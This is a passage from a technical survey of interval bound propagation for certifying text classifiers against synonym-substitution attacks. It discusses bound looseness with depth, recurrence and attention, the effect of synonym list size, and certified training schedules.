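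This condition holds for a small enough box around any input that puts no ReLU exactly at zero. Mao and colleagues use this to define a local tightness, which compares how fast the exact and IBP radii grow as the box expands from a point. With random weights, each unit is inactive with probability one half, so on average half of the paths remain. For wide layers, halving the number of paths raises the tightness by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, from 0.056 to about 0.079 at width 500. Simulations on handwritten digits gave factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, close to the predicted 1.414.

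The analysis becomes approximate when a ReLU unit's input interval contains both negative and positive numbers. Such a unit is called unstable because it is active for some inputs and inactive for others. Mao and colleagues compared the local tightness with the true value, computed by mixed-integer programming, an exact but slow method, on a three-layer convolutional network for handwritten digits. The average error was at most 0.5% when each pixel could change by up to 0.05, and 2.2% at 0.1. They note that only about 1% of units are unstable for the networks and pixel changes that researchers usually study.

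Word substitutions may well make more units unstable, since replacing a word can substantially change all 300 numbers in its vector. In the three-word example, one of the two hidden units was unstable, with the interval $[-1, 2.5]$ before its ReLU. The local formula is therefore less reliable for text, although the loss of cancellation is the same.

IBP also loses precision at unstable units because it ignores how a unit's output depends on its input. Suppose $t$ lies in $[-1,1]$, one unit computes $\operatorname{ReLU}(t)$, and another computes $t + 1$. The first minus the second always lies in $[-1,0]$, but IBP gives the units the intervals $[0,1]$ and $[0,2]$, whose difference is $[-2,1]$. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) contrasts IBP's box for an unstable ReLU with the convex hull of the ReLU's input-output pairs, which is a triangle. In this example,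 bounding the difference over the triangle gives exactly $[-1,0]$.

These errors can prevent IBP from certifying a correct prediction. Mao and colleagues give the example of a small ReLU network with two inputs between −1 and 1. The wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the right one, but IBP can only prove that the wrong class scores at most 0.6 above the right one.

### Deeper and wider image classifiers

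Training against the IBP bounds raises $\tau$ far above its initial value, so the results for random weights describe networks before training. Depth still matters after training. Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 2/255 of its range and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify.

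Mao and colleagues used the training images because they wanted to know how well each network could fit its objective. Certified accuracy peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though deeper networks can represent more functions and should fit at least as well. Tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose. They interpret the rise as a sign of stronger regularization, meaning that training restricted the weights more severely to keep the bounds usable, which reduced accuracy. They note that seven-layer networks are also the popular choice in research on certified training.

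Width had a different effect. As the width of a seven-layer network increased from half to 16 times the standard size, certified accuracy on the training images kept rising, though by less each time, and tightness declined only gradually. The same pattern appeared in a fully connected network with six hidden layers, trained with IBP on handwritten digits for pixel changes of up to 0.1.

| Units per hidden layer | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness $\tau$ |
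|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.70% | 67.71% | 0.871 |
| 200 | 88.42% | 73.77% | 0.857 |
| 400 | 90.31% | 79.89% | 0.803 |

The widest network has the loosest bounds of the three but the highest certified accuracy. A lower $\tau$ therefore need not reduce certified accuracy if the network separates the classes by a larger margin relative to its intervals.

The gains were much smaller for larger convolutional networks. Doubling the width of an IBP-trained seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% for pixel changes of 2/255. For changes of 8/255, certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98%, although the paper describes greater width as an improvement in every setting. Differences this small could be noise. Mao and colleagues certified these networks with a more precise verifier than IBP, so the figures reflect how robust the networks are as well as how tight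 their intervals are.

Narrow layers also make boxes grow. Suppose the data vary in only $k$ directions within a space of many more dimensions. A linear network can compress each input to $k$ numbers and reconstruct it perfectly, but Mao and colleagues show that a box around the input still grows when the $k$ directions are random. IBP multiplies the box's radius by about $2k/\pi$ on average, and even the smallest box that contains every possible output grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{2k/\pi}$. For $k = 100$, these factors are about 64 and 8. A layer as wide as the input could avoid this growth by copying every coordinate.

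It is unclear whether extra width would help text classifiers as much. Jia and colleagues found that their IBP-trained convolutional network for film reviews fitted even the training data poorly. It correctly classified 86% of unaltered training reviews, while an ordinarily trained network reached 89% on test reviews. Making the network deeper or wider did not solve the problem, but they suggested that better optimization or tighter bounds might.

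Huang and colleagues used only shallow networks, partly because these are easier to train with IBP. They expected the bounds to loosen as layers were added, and in 2019 they listed tighter bounds for deeper models as future work.

### A long text makes a recurrent network deep

The convolutional networks in both 2019 papers have the same number of layers whatever the length of the text. A recurrent network applies its update once for every word, so information from the first word of a 300-word review passes through 300 updates.

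In a linear recurrent network, for example, the state after word $t$ is $h_t = W h_{t-1} + x_t$, where $x_t$ is the word's vector. After 100 further words, the first word contributes $W^{100} x_1$ to the state. If the first word's box has radii $r$, the exact radii of that contribution are $|W^{100}|\, r$, but IBP computes $|W|^{100}\, r$.

Now let $W$ be the matrix $H$ divided by $\sqrt{2}$, which preserves the length of every vector. After an even number of updates, the first word's contribution is $x_1$ again. If each coordinate of $x_1$ has radius 1, the exact radius is still 1 after 100 updates. The IBP radius grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ at each update and reaches $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$.

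An LSTM limits this growth because its activation functions keep the state it passes to the next word between −1 and 1. Loose bounds therefore appear as intervals that fill this whole range, and the interval $[-1,1]$ is useless for a proof because it holds for every input. The memory update by itself would loosen the bounds little, since a fixed forget gate would only multiply each coordinate by a number between 0 and 1. However, the network computes its gates from the previous state with a matrix of positive and negative weights, and interval propagation loses the cancellation between their terms. The update then multiplies the forget gate by a memory that depends on the same earlier words, and interval propagation ignores this shared dependence.

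Jia and colleagues attributed the LSTM's weaker results on film reviews to its long computation paths, which can make loose bounds looser. Their LSTM reads each review in both directions and averages the states. The table gives accuracy under the genetic attack, followed by certified accuracy, for 1,000 test reviews.

| Training | Bag of words | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6% / 0.8% | 7.9% / 0.1% | 6.9% / 0.0% |
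| Random substitutions added | 34.6% / 3.5% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 33.0% / 0.0% |
| IBP | 70.5% / 68.9% | 75.0% / 74.2% | 64.7% / 63.0% |

Without IBP training, the three models withstand the attack about equally often, but IBP certifies none of the 1,000 reviews for the LSTM. After IBP training, the LSTM's certified accuracy is 11.2 points below that of the convolutional network. Loose bounds at test time account for at most 1.7 points of this gap, because the LSTM withstands the attack on only 64.7% of the reviews. Loose bounds during training may have contributed to the rest of the gap by making the LSTM harder to train.

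IBP can work even over long paths, as Jia and colleagues showed with an artificial memory task. Each text is a random sequence of 3 to 10 words, and the correct label is 1 if the first and last words are the same and 0 otherwise. The attacker may replace each word in between with any word in the vocabulary. An LSTM reads the sequence from left to right, and a two-layer network predicts the label from its final state. The LSTM therefore has to retain information about the first word until the end, regardless of the words in between. A bag-of-words model can't solve the task because it ignores word order.

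After training on 4,000 sequences, the LSTM had a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 test sequences. Jia and colleagues used a state of 300 numbers and trained the network normally for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). They then phased in the IBP objective over another 50 epochs and kept it at full strength for the last 17. Without the initial normal training, the network settled on a poor solution.

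The result shows that an LSTM can carry information through several updates and still be certified. But the task favours IBP, because the attacker can change only words that are irrelevant to the answer. An LSTM could solve it by storing the first word in coordinates that the middle words barely affect, which would keep those coordinates' intervals narrow. In a film review, the attacker can change the words that express the opinion, and there may be hundreds of words instead of ten.

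### Attention layers and BERT

Attention compares distant words directly, which reduces the number of steps between them, but it also multiplies uncertain quantities. Doubling all the input radii of an affine layer doubles its output radii. The product of two numbers in $[-r,r]$ lies in $[-r^2,r^2]$, so doubling $r$ makes the interval for the product four times as wide. In a Transformer's self-attention layers, which compare every word of a text with every other, a substitution can affect both vectors in a dot product. The layer then multiplies the resulting attention weights by further vectors that depend on the words.

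The softmax bounds, which allow attention weights that don't sum to one, can become very loose in a long text. Suppose a text has 100 words, the score intervals are so wide that every weight could be almost anything between 0 and 1, and the layer averages values in $[-1,1]$. A true weighted average also lies in $[-1,1]$, but IBP bounds each of the 100 terms separately and returns an interval close to $[-100,100]$, which then enters the next layer.

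IBP can still work well with a single attention step. On SNLI, the attention model that Jia and colleagues trained with IBP had a certified accuracy of 72.4% and an accuracy under attack of 73.7%, compared with 72.7% and 75.0% for their bag-of-words model. This task is easier for IBP because the premise side of each comparison is fixed. But Xu and colleagues trained a Transformer with IBP, so self-attention doesn't rule out the method either.

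BERT, a pretrained Transformer whose base version has twelve layers, is a much larger challenge. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) implemented a version of BERT with IBP and tried to certify it against word substitutions. The attempt failed, and their results table lists "N.A." for its certified accuracy on both collections of reviews. They explain that the interval bounds grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use. This result does not rule out success with a different training procedure.

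Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by using IBP only for a shallow convolutional encoder placed in front of BERT. The encoder turns a text $x$ into a list of numbers $s_i(x)$, and IBP computes an interval $[\ell_i, u_i]$ for each number. No permitted substitution can move the encoder's output further than

$$\hat{R}(x) = \sqrt{\sum_i \max\big(u_i - s_i(x),\; s_i(x) - \ell_i\big)^2}.$$

They then add random noise to the encoder's output many times and classify each noisy version with BERT, rather than passing the intervals through it. If one class wins by a large enough majority, a statistical argument guarantees that it would still win after any shift of the encoder's output up to a certain distance. If that distance is at least $\hat{R}(x)$, the prediction holds for every permitted text.

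This combination certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, compared with 68.60% and 83.81% for a convolutional network trained and certified with IBP alone. (The IBP figure for IMDB is lower than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported. Zhao and colleagues did not filter the synonyms with a language model, so the attacker had more choices.) The guarantee is weaker than a pure IBP certificate because it holds with 99.9% confidence instead of certainty. Certification also takes much more computation, with about 30,000 noisy samples needed for each text.

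Randomized smoothing, which adds noise and counts predictions, works for models of any depth because it doesn't analyze the layers. For this reason, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this general approach instead of propagating intervals.

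## Why more synonyms loosen the bounds

A longer list of synonyms can prevent IBP from certifying a prediction in any network, even a shallow one. Sometimes the proof fails because an added word changes the prediction. In other cases the prediction still holds for every permitted text, but the added words widen the intervals so much that IBP can no longer prove it.

Both cases can occur in the small network with hidden units $h_1 = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$ and $h_2 = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and output $s = h_1 + 0.5\,h_2 - 0.6$. IBP certified this network for "good", "great" and "fine" when the bounds started after the first layer. We now add a fourth word, either "superb" at $(2, 3.5)$ or "passable" at $(0, 1)$.

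| List | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Lowest output of any word | IBP's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the three words | $[0.5, 1]$ | $[0.5, 4]$ | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| with "superb" | $[0, 1]$ | $[0.5, 5.5]$ | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| with "passable" | $[0, 1]$ | $[0.5, 4]$ | −0.1 | −0.35 |

"Superb" has an output of 2.15, so the classifier labels it correctly by a wide margin. The proof still fails with "superb" in the list, because the word's $h_1$ is zero and IBP combines that zero with the $h_2$ of "fine". "Passable" has an output of −0.1, so the classifier mislabels it. IBP returns the same lower bound for both lists.

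A fall in certified accuracy doesn't show whether the model has become less robust or the bounds have become looser. Distinguishing the two also requires the exact robust accuracy. The difference between exact and certified accuracy is the share of test texts that are robust but IBP fails to certify. Computing exact accuracy usually requires enumerating the allowed substitutions, which limits such comparisons to short texts and small substitution budgets.

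### A longer list never narrows an interval

Suppose one list $S(x,i)$ is contained in a longer list $S'(x,i)$ at every position. A minimum over more words is never higher and a maximum is never lower, so

$$\ell'_{ij} \le \ell_{ij} \quad\text{and}\quad u'_{ij} \ge u_{ij}$$

for every coordinate $j$. The box for the longer list contains the box for the shorter one.

Each rule for affine units, monotone activations, products and single softmax weights returns the exact range of its operation over the input intervals, so widening those intervals can't shrink the range. By induction over the computation graph, every interval computed after adding synonyms to a list contains the corresponding interval for the shorter list, and the lower bound on the margin can't rise. If IBP certifies a text with the longer list, it also certifies that text with the shorter one.

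For a fixed network, adding synonyms never raises certified accuracy. It never raises robust accuracy either, because the attacker keeps all the old options. The gap between the two can widen or narrow. Adding "superb" widens it by turning a certified text into one that is safe but uncertified. Adding a word that flips the prediction on a safe but uncertified text narrows the gap, because the text no longer counts as robust. A new word inside the existing box does not change the certificate.

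This argument applies only when the same network is used with both lists. A network trained against longer lists has different weights, and its certified accuracy could be higher or lower. By the same argument, any certificate that holds for the full training list also holds for the filtered one, so Jia and colleagues can safely leave the language-model filter until test time.

### How much a new word widens the box

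A new word widens the box in exactly those coordinates where its vector lies below the old minimum or above the old maximum. One outlying vector can therefore widen the box more than many vectors near the middle. If a word's vector lies outside the old range in 200 of the 300 coordinates, it widens 200 intervals, and the other synonyms cannot narrow them.

Suppose the vectors in a list are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each of $n$ words is then equally likely to have the lowest value in a given coordinate, and equally likely to have the highest. The last word added therefore widens the interval with probability $2/n$. This probability is 1 for the second word, $2/3$ for the third and $2/9$ for the ninth, so the ninth word widens the interval in about 67 of the 300 coordinates on average.

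If each coordinate follows a standard normal distribution, one can also calculate the average width of its interval. A number $t$ lies inside the interval unless all $n$ values are below it or all are above it. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a single value is below $t$. Adding up the probability that $t$ lies inside, over all $t$, gives the expected width:

$$R_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Big(1 - \Phi(t)^n - \big(1-\Phi(t)\big)^n\Big)\, dt.$$

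If the words' values in one embedding dimension were independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected width of the interval containing them would be 1.13 standard deviations for two words, 2.33 for five, 2.97 for nine and 3.73 for twenty. The first synonym widens the interval most, from zero to 1.13, while going from nine words to twenty adds only 0.76.

These figures are illustrative, not measured from real synonyms, whose vectors tend to be similar. Suppose each coordinate is the sum of a part shared by all the synonyms and a part specific to each word, with correlation $\rho$ between any two synonyms. The shared part shifts the interval without widening it, so the expected width becomes $\sqrt{1-\rho}\,R_n$. With a correlation of 0.8, nine words give an expected width of 1.33 instead of 2.97.

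Real lists are also ordered, unlike random draws. Jia and colleagues take the nearest neighbours of each word, so extending a list from eight neighbours to sixteen would add words farther away than the first eight. If distances in the counter-fitted space broadly match those between the classifier's own vectors, an added neighbour should be extreme with probability greater than $2/n$.

### Eight dimensions against 300

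The convex hull of nine word vectors has at most eight dimensions, and each additional word adds at most one. A box around just two word vectors extends in all 300 dimensions if they differ in every coordinate.

This difference affects the bounds on individual units. With nine words, there are at least 292 independent directions in which all the words have the same score. A unit whose weights point in one of these directions can't tell the words apart, so its exact range is a single number. IBP still gives it an interval of width

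$$\sum_j |a_j|\,(u_{ij} - \ell_{ij}),$$

which is positive as soon as some coordinate with a non-zero weight varies. For example, "good" at $(1,1)$ and "great" at $(2,2)$ both score zero on $x_1 - x_2$. The box around them is $[1,2] \times [1,2]$, which gives the interval $[-1,1]$.

Most units' weights don't line up so neatly. If the coordinates are independent and normal, each word's score is also normal, with standard deviation $\lVert a \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}$. The exact range of the score over $n$ words therefore has an expected width of $R_n \lVert a \rVert_2$, while the box has an expected width of $R_n \sum_j |a_j|$. For weights drawn from a normal distribution in 300 dimensions, the second width is about 13.8 times the first. The table shows both widths for weights scaled so that $\lVert a \rVert_2 = 1$.

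| Words in the list | Exact width | Width from the box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 15.6 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 32.1 | 29.8 |
| 9 | 2.97 | 41.0 | 38.1 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 51.6 | 47.9 |

The ratio is the same in every row because, in this simple model, both widths grow by the same factor as the list gets longer. A longer list therefore doesn't make the box looser relative to the exact range. But the prediction has a fixed margin, and the certificate depends on whether the interval fits inside it. A margin that comfortably exceeds the exact variation for nine words may be far too small for the box. The ratio depends on the weights and the axes. It would be 1 for a unit that uses a single coordinate, and at most $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17.3, for any unit. Correlation between the synonyms shrinks both widths by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio.

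### From one word to a whole text

How the widths at different positions combine depends on the network. The simplest model that Jia and colleagues use for film reviews averages the word vectors. If $r_{ij}$ is the radius of coordinate $j$ at position $i$, the radius of the average is

$$\bar r_j = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} r_{ij}.$$

A word without synonyms has radius zero. If a share $p$ of the words have synonyms, with an average radius of $r$, the average vector has radius $p\,r$, regardless of the text's length. A 300-word review with 33 replaceable words has a radius of $0.11\,r$, and so does a 600-word review with 66. With nine choices per replaceable word, the shorter review has about $3 \times 10^{31}$ variants and the longer one about $10^{63}$, so the number of permitted texts is a poor guide to how wide the intervals are.

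The share of replaceable words can be well below one. In the vocabulary of 50,000 words that Jia and colleagues use, 24,389 words have no neighbours at all, and the attacker can't touch them. (The share in running text will differ, because some words are much more common than others.)

Convolutional networks that average over the text behave similarly. A filter that spans three words adds up the weighted radii of those three positions, so one replaceable word widens three of the filter's outputs. The average then divides by the number of outputs, so its width again depends on the share of replaceable words. The convolutional networks in *S-GBT* instead use max-pooling, which keeps only each filter's highest value across the text. The interval of a maximum runs from the largest lower bound to the largest upper bound. It is never wider than the widest input interval, so widths at different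 positions don't add up.

The words' radii add up in a model that sums the word vectors, such as the bag-of-words model for SNLI. The total radius is $L\,p\,r$, which doubles when the text doubles in length. The evidence for the correct label may double as well, so a longer text isn't always harder to certify. If the score were linear with no constant term, repeating a sentence would double both the margin and its interval, leaving the certificate unchanged. Long texts become harder to certify when most of their words are irrelevant to the label but still have synonyms.

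In a recurrent network, each word's interval also passes through all the later updates. Suppose that each update multiplies the existing radius by $\rho$ (here a growth factor, no longer a correlation) and adds the radius $r$ of the next word. After $t$ words, the total is

$$r\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^{t-1}).$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, this never exceeds $10r$, however long the text is. With $\rho = 1.1$, it reaches about $1{,}160r$ after 50 words and $138{,}000r$ after 100, unless activation functions cap it. Both the share of replaceable words and the length of the text then matter.

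The effects of many small substitutions can add up in an ordinary network's actual predictions as well as in its bounds. Jia and colleagues counted how many words the genetic attack changed to fool their convolutional networks on film reviews. With ordinary training, changing a couple of words was sometimes enough, but many errors took more. In one review the attack changed 15 words, turning "looked very cheesy" into "seemed supremely dorky" among other changes. With IBP training, errors that needed many changes almost disappeared, and the attack either succeeded after a couple of changes or failed. The wide intervals for an ordinary network therefore partly reflect a real vulnerability to many substitutions.

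### Larger budgets

A larger budget $\delta$ permits more texts without adding words to any synonym list. In the simplex bound of Huang and colleagues, each corner for a smaller budget lies on the line between the original text and the matching corner for a larger one. The region for the smaller budget is therefore contained in the region for the larger one, so a fixed network's certified accuracy can't rise as the budget grows.

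In their SST results, accuracy under attack, exhaustive accuracy and certified accuracy all decline overall as the budget grows from one to six. Networks trained with IBP could still be certified on a sizable number of sentences at the largest budgets. For word substitutions, accuracy under the HotFlip attack levelled off, while enumeration kept finding new errors.

Enumeration on SST was feasible only up to five changed words or three typing errors. Beyond those limits, the curves can't show how much of the decline is a real loss of robustness and how much comes from looser bounds.

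Some of the looseness probably comes from the simplex, which multiplies the largest gain by $\delta$ even though each further change has to use a position with a smaller gain. With the earlier gains of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the simplex gives the exact total for one change but overstates it by 0.2 for two changes and by 0.6 for three.

With the ordinary box, by contrast, the gap narrows as the budget grows, because certified accuracy doesn't depend on the budget and robust accuracy can only fall towards it. Bounds that do depend on the budget certify fewer examples as it grows. Xu and colleagues trained an LSTM with linear bounds on a schedule that favoured single changes, and its certified accuracy fell from 77.3% with one change to 72.0% with six. They tabulate only certified accuracy at these budgets, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from new errors and how much from looser bounds.

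### The same synonyms, closer together

Huang and colleagues suspected that their bounds were loose for ordinary networks because the word vectors of synonyms can be far apart. They tested this by repeating the word-level experiments on SST with counter-fitted vectors, which place synonyms closer together. The attacker's synonym list stayed the same, so only the word vectors and the networks trained on them changed.

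Certified accuracy rose substantially for all the training methods, especially at budgets of one to three changes. The largest gain was 33.2%, for an ordinarily trained network and a single change. Huang and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. Percentage points seem more likely. IBP had previously failed to certify most sentences for such networks, so a relative increase of a third would add at most about 17 points, which fits less well with their description of a substantial improvement.

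Accuracy under attack and exhaustive accuracy also improved, so the gain came partly from more robust networks and not only from tighter bounds. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly. The test somewhat favours the method, because counter-fitting used word pairs from PPDB, the same database that supplied the attacker's synonyms. It therefore moved the vectors of many words the attacker may exchange closer together. With a different synonym list, loose bounds might have helped the attacker less before counter-fitting, and the new vectors might help the defender less.

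Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why distance matters. They relate the bound on the output to the largest distance, in each coordinate, between a word and any of its synonyms:

$$d_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \big|\phi(x_i)_j - \phi(w)_j\big|.$$

Since the original word is on the list, the box extends at most $d_{ij}$ on either side of it and exactly $d_{ij}$ on at least one side. Its width is therefore between $d_{ij}$ and $2d_{ij}$. This range doesn't depend directly on the number of synonyms, so twenty words close to the original can give a smaller box than a single distant one. Training the word vectors to reduce these distances raised certified accuracy on IMDB from 76.73% to 84.78% with the same synonym lists.

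### Lists of different lengths in practice

A direct test would keep the task and the network fixed and vary the number of synonyms per word. Comparing papers can't replace such a test, because Jia and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and *S-GBT* all use a word's eight nearest neighbours, subject to a limit on distance or similarity. Their results therefore provide little evidence about lists of four or sixteen.

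Some papers used different lists for the same reviews. The earlier IBP results on IMDB, for example, were 74.2% with the language-model filter and 68.60% without it. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, report 79.74% for the method of Jia and colleagues with a list of all words above a similarity threshold. The lists may not explain these differences on their own, because the network and its training also affect the results. Wang and colleagues obtained 76.73% with a larger convolutional network and careful tuning, compared with 67.83% for the earlier network on the same lists. That difference of almost nine points is larger than the 5.6 points between the filtered and unfiltered results.

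*S-GBT* remarks that ARC, another method that propagates a box through the network, becomes less effective as the number of allowed substitutions grows. This agrees with the argument from nested boxes, but the paper doesn't measure ARC's decline.

Ye and colleagues use a form of randomized smoothing, which replaces the words of a text at random many times, classifies each version and takes the majority vote. They vary $K$, the number of words each random replacement can come from, rather than the size of the attacker's word set.

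| $K$ | Ordinary accuracy on IMDB | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

As the replacement sets grow, certified accuracy rises at first because two synonyms with large sets tend to share many replacements, so the attacker's swap changes the random versions of the text very little. When the sets are very large, the random replacements destroy too much of the meaning, and ordinary accuracy collapses.

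Enlarging the attacker's synonym list loosens this method's bounds, as it does with IBP. For each word, the certificate uses the smallest overlap between its replacement set and that of any synonym, so adding a synonym can lower that minimum but never raise it. The certificate then multiplies these minimum overlaps across positions. If 33 words each have an overlap of 99%, the product is about 72%, and the vote share of any class could shift by up to 28 percentage points. The winning class needs a lead of more than 56 points for a certificate. Unlike the radius in an averaging model, the possible shift grows with the number of replaceable words, even if their share of the text stays the same.

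## Training the network so that the bounds are tight

The width of the intervals depends on the network's weights as well as on the synonyms, so one can train a network to keep the intervals narrow. Certified training does this by including the bounds in the loss. In 2019, Jia and colleagues used it to raise the certified accuracy of a convolutional network on film reviews from 0.1% to 74.2%, with the same architecture and synonym lists.

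### A loss that counts the worst case

Let $f(x,y)$ be the ordinary loss on a training text, and let $u(x,y)$ be the highest loss that IBP's bounds allow. Jia and colleagues minimize the sum, over all training texts, of

$$(1-\kappa)\, f(x,y) + \kappa\, u(x,y), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1.$$

With $\kappa = 0$ this is ordinary training, and with $\kappa = 1$ only the worst case counts. They settled on 0.8 for film reviews and 0.5 for SNLI. (Huang and colleagues use $\kappa$ for the weight of the ordinary loss instead.)

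We can compute the second term for the small network that classifies "good", "great" and "fine". For a positive text, the usual cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the network's output. The loss falls as $s$ rises, so the lower bound on $s$ gives an upper bound on the loss. The network outputs 1.4 for "good", which gives a loss of 0.22. IBP's lower bound over the box around the three words is −0.35, which gives a loss of 0.88. With $\kappa = 0.8$, the loss that training minimizes is $0.2 \times 0.22 + 0.8 \times 0.88$, or about 0.75.

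Because IBP is sound, $u$ is never below the loss on the worst permitted text, so a small $u$ guarantees a small worst-case loss. Training on attacked examples gives no such guarantee, since the attack may miss the worst text. Jia and colleagues' own reason for ruling it out was that an attack search at every training step would take far too long.

Computing $u$ takes the same kinds of operations as running the network, so standard software can calculate its gradient. For an affine score with weights $a_j$, the lower bound over a box with centre $\mu$ and radius $r$ is

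$$\sum_j a_j \mu_j + b - \sum_j |a_j|\, r_j.$$

The last sum penalizes the weights. The penalty on a weight grows with how much the synonyms differ in its coordinate, and is zero if they agree. Training therefore shifts the network towards features that all the synonyms share.

The loss also rewards a network for relying on words the attacker can't replace. To limit this, Jia and colleagues delete words outside the vocabulary of the synonym lists. But nearly half of the 50,000 words in that vocabulary have no synonyms on the lists, and the network can still rely on those. Some of the certified accuracy may therefore come from gaps in the lists, and the experiments don't show how much.

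### Growing the box during training

At the start of training the intervals are so wide that the worst-case loss gives little useful guidance. Gowal and colleagues had found with images that training goes better if it starts with small perturbations and enlarges them gradually. Jia and colleagues do the same by shrinking each box towards the vector of the original word:

$$\ell_{ij} \leftarrow \phi(x_i)_j - \epsilon\,\big(\phi(x_i)_j - \ell_{ij}\big), \qquad u_{ij} \leftarrow \phi(x_i)_j + \epsilon\,\big(u_{ij} - \phi(x_i)_j\big).$$

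At $\epsilon = 0$ the box is a single point, and at $\epsilon = 1$ it has its full size. They raise $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 in equal steps over 20 to 50 epochs, depending on the model, and raise $\kappa$ from 0 to its final value over the same period. They then continue training with both at their final values and keep the version of the model with the highest certified accuracy on held-out data.

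In the three-word example, the full box is $[0,2] \times [0.5,2]$ and the original word is "good" at $(1,1)$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the box is $[0.5, 1.5] \times [0.75, 1.5]$, and IBP's lower bound on the output is 0.025. The bound is positive, but it certifies no substitution, because neither "great" nor "fine" lies in the smaller box. Small boxes only help with training, and a certificate requires the full box.

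Jia and colleagues tested the schedule by fixing $\epsilon$ at 1, $\kappa$ at its final value, or both, from the start. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews held out from training.

| Schedule | Bag of words | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box and $\kappa$ both grow | 68.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Full box from the start, $\kappa$ grows | 46.6% | 67.6% | 43.7% |
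| Box grows, $\kappa$ fixed | 69.8% | 74.5% | 63.0% |
| Both fixed | 66.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

They conclude that growing the box is important and growing $\kappa$ is not. But the size of the benefit from growing the box depends on which rows one compares. With $\kappa$ fixed, it adds 9.2 points for the convolutional network but only 3.5 for the bag of words and 1.0 for the LSTM, which could be noise on 1,000 reviews. The large losses for those two models appear only when the box is kept at full size while $\kappa$ starts near zero. This may be because a small $\kappa$ lets the network first learn weights with very loose bounds, which later training has to undo.

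### What the word layer learns

Jia and colleagues needed both the schedule and the learned linear layer $g$ with its ReLU to make training work. They apply $g$ and the ReLU to each pretrained word vector before constructing the box.

The radii $r_j$ in the penalty depend on $g$, so the gradient changes the word vectors as well as the weights that act on them. Training can rotate the vectors so that a box fits their hull more closely, or move synonyms nearer to each other. The ReLU can also narrow the box. If $g$ is negative in some coordinate for every word on a list, the ReLU sets those values to zero, and the interval in that coordinate has no width.

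Without the layer, a convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development reviews. It did no better when Jia and colleagues kept the layer but drew the box around the pretrained vectors before applying it, which gives looser bounds. IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so giving every review the same label would achieve about 50% certified accuracy. Both networks had therefore learned almost nothing that IBP could certify.

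To see what the layer had learned, they measured the width of each word's box before and after the transformation. They divided the width in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation over the whole vocabulary, so that shrinking all the vectors would not count as an improvement. The transformed box was narrower than the original for 78.2% of the words that have synonyms after IBP training, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

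This confirms that IBP training makes the boxes smaller, but not that they fit the hulls better, which was the layer's stated purpose. A box also shrinks when the synonyms move closer together.

### Accuracy gained and lost

On film reviews, the convolutional network's accuracy under attack was 75.0% with IBP training, compared with 35.2% when it was trained instead on the reviews plus four randomly altered copies of each.

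The same comparison on all 9,824 test pairs of SNLI gives a different picture. The table shows accuracy under attack followed by certified accuracy.

| Training | Bag of words | Attention model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.5% / 2.3% | 40.3% / 1.4% |
| Random substitutions added | 68.5% / 7.7% | 70.8% / 1.4% |
| IBP | 75.0% / 72.7% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

For the attention model, IBP training improves accuracy under attack by only 2.9 points over training on random substitutions, compared with about 40 points for the convolutional network on film reviews. SNLI hypotheses are single sentences, so a few random variants cover much more of what an attacker can do than they do for a film review. IBP training helps the attention model mainly by making its robustness provable, raising certified accuracy from 1.4% to 72.4%.

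IBP training lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on film reviews, and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words model on SNLI. Each training epoch also took two to four times as long.

The 81% helps to explain why certified accuracy is only 74.2%. The network misclassifies about 19% of the unaltered reviews, the attack causes errors on another 6%, and less than 1% remain undecided. For this network, tighter bounds at test time could certify at most those undecided reviews, so any larger improvement has to come from training a better classifier.

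Jia and colleagues also varied the final value of $\kappa$ between 0.01 and 1, which trades accuracy on unaltered reviews for robustness. Training with random substitutions offered no comparable trade-off, and even with 64 altered copies of each review, the network was far less robust than one trained with IBP.

After IBP training, the attack mostly flipped correct predictions that the network had been unsure about. The network had been more than 70% confident in only 14% of these predictions, compared with 92% after ordinary training and 87% after training with random substitutions. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning that an attacker could overturn the IBP-trained network's prediction, but it would miss most of the vulnerable predictions from the other two networks.

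### Training the word vectors directly

The learned layer receives only an indirect signal to narrow the boxes, through the classification loss. Wang and colleagues add a loss that acts on the word vectors themselves. It builds on the distance $d_{ij}$, the furthest that any synonym lies from the original word $x_i$ in coordinate $j$. Their loss for that word is

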